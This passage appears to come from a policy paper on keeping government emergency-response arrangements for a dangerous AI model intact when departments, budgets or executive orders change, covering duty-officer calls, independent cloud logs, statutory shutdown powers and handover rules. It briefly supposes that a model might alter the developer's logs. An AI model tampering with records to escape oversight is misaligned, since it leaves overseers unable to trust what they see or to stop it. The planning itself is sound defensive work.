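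| A government reserve pays for computing power | The reserve is in another department's budget | The new budget cancels it | The developer withdraws its offer of free credits | Other victims need the same machines |

The first line is easy to improve. The developer's security duty officer should make the call, because that post exists under almost any structure, and should call a national cyber desk that is likely to outlast the task force. Both sides need a backup channel outside their normal networks and a standing agreement that the first call does not need a lawyer's approval.

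For the second line, the cloud provider can keep its own record of what the rented machines did. This record would cover much less than the developer's logs, but it would still be available if the developer stopped cooperating or the model had altered those logs. The agreement on access should belong to the testing function and move with it to any new department.

The third line needs a statute, because a president can revoke an executive order no matter how good the paperwork is. The statute should give the power to a post, name two deputies and let a judge hear the provider's objections after the machines are off. Until Congress passes one, the unit should write down which existing powers it would use and ask the provider in advance whether it would comply voluntarily.

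Engineers from a second developer could take over the fourth line if the first developer lost its team or its tools. They would need a description detailed enough to recognise the model, and the model's owner would be reluctant to give that to a competitor. The owner could instead leave a sealed copy of the description with the testing institute. On the fifth line, the contract with the researchers should include the government's right to interrupt research on its own machines, so that this right doesn't depend on one minister's budget.

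Apart from the statute, these repairs take a few weeks of staff time. They also need a rule for the period just after a change, when the old owner has stopped work and the new one has not started. The old owner of each line could stay responsible until the new one has signed for it and answered a practice call, even if that means keeping the duty phone for another month.
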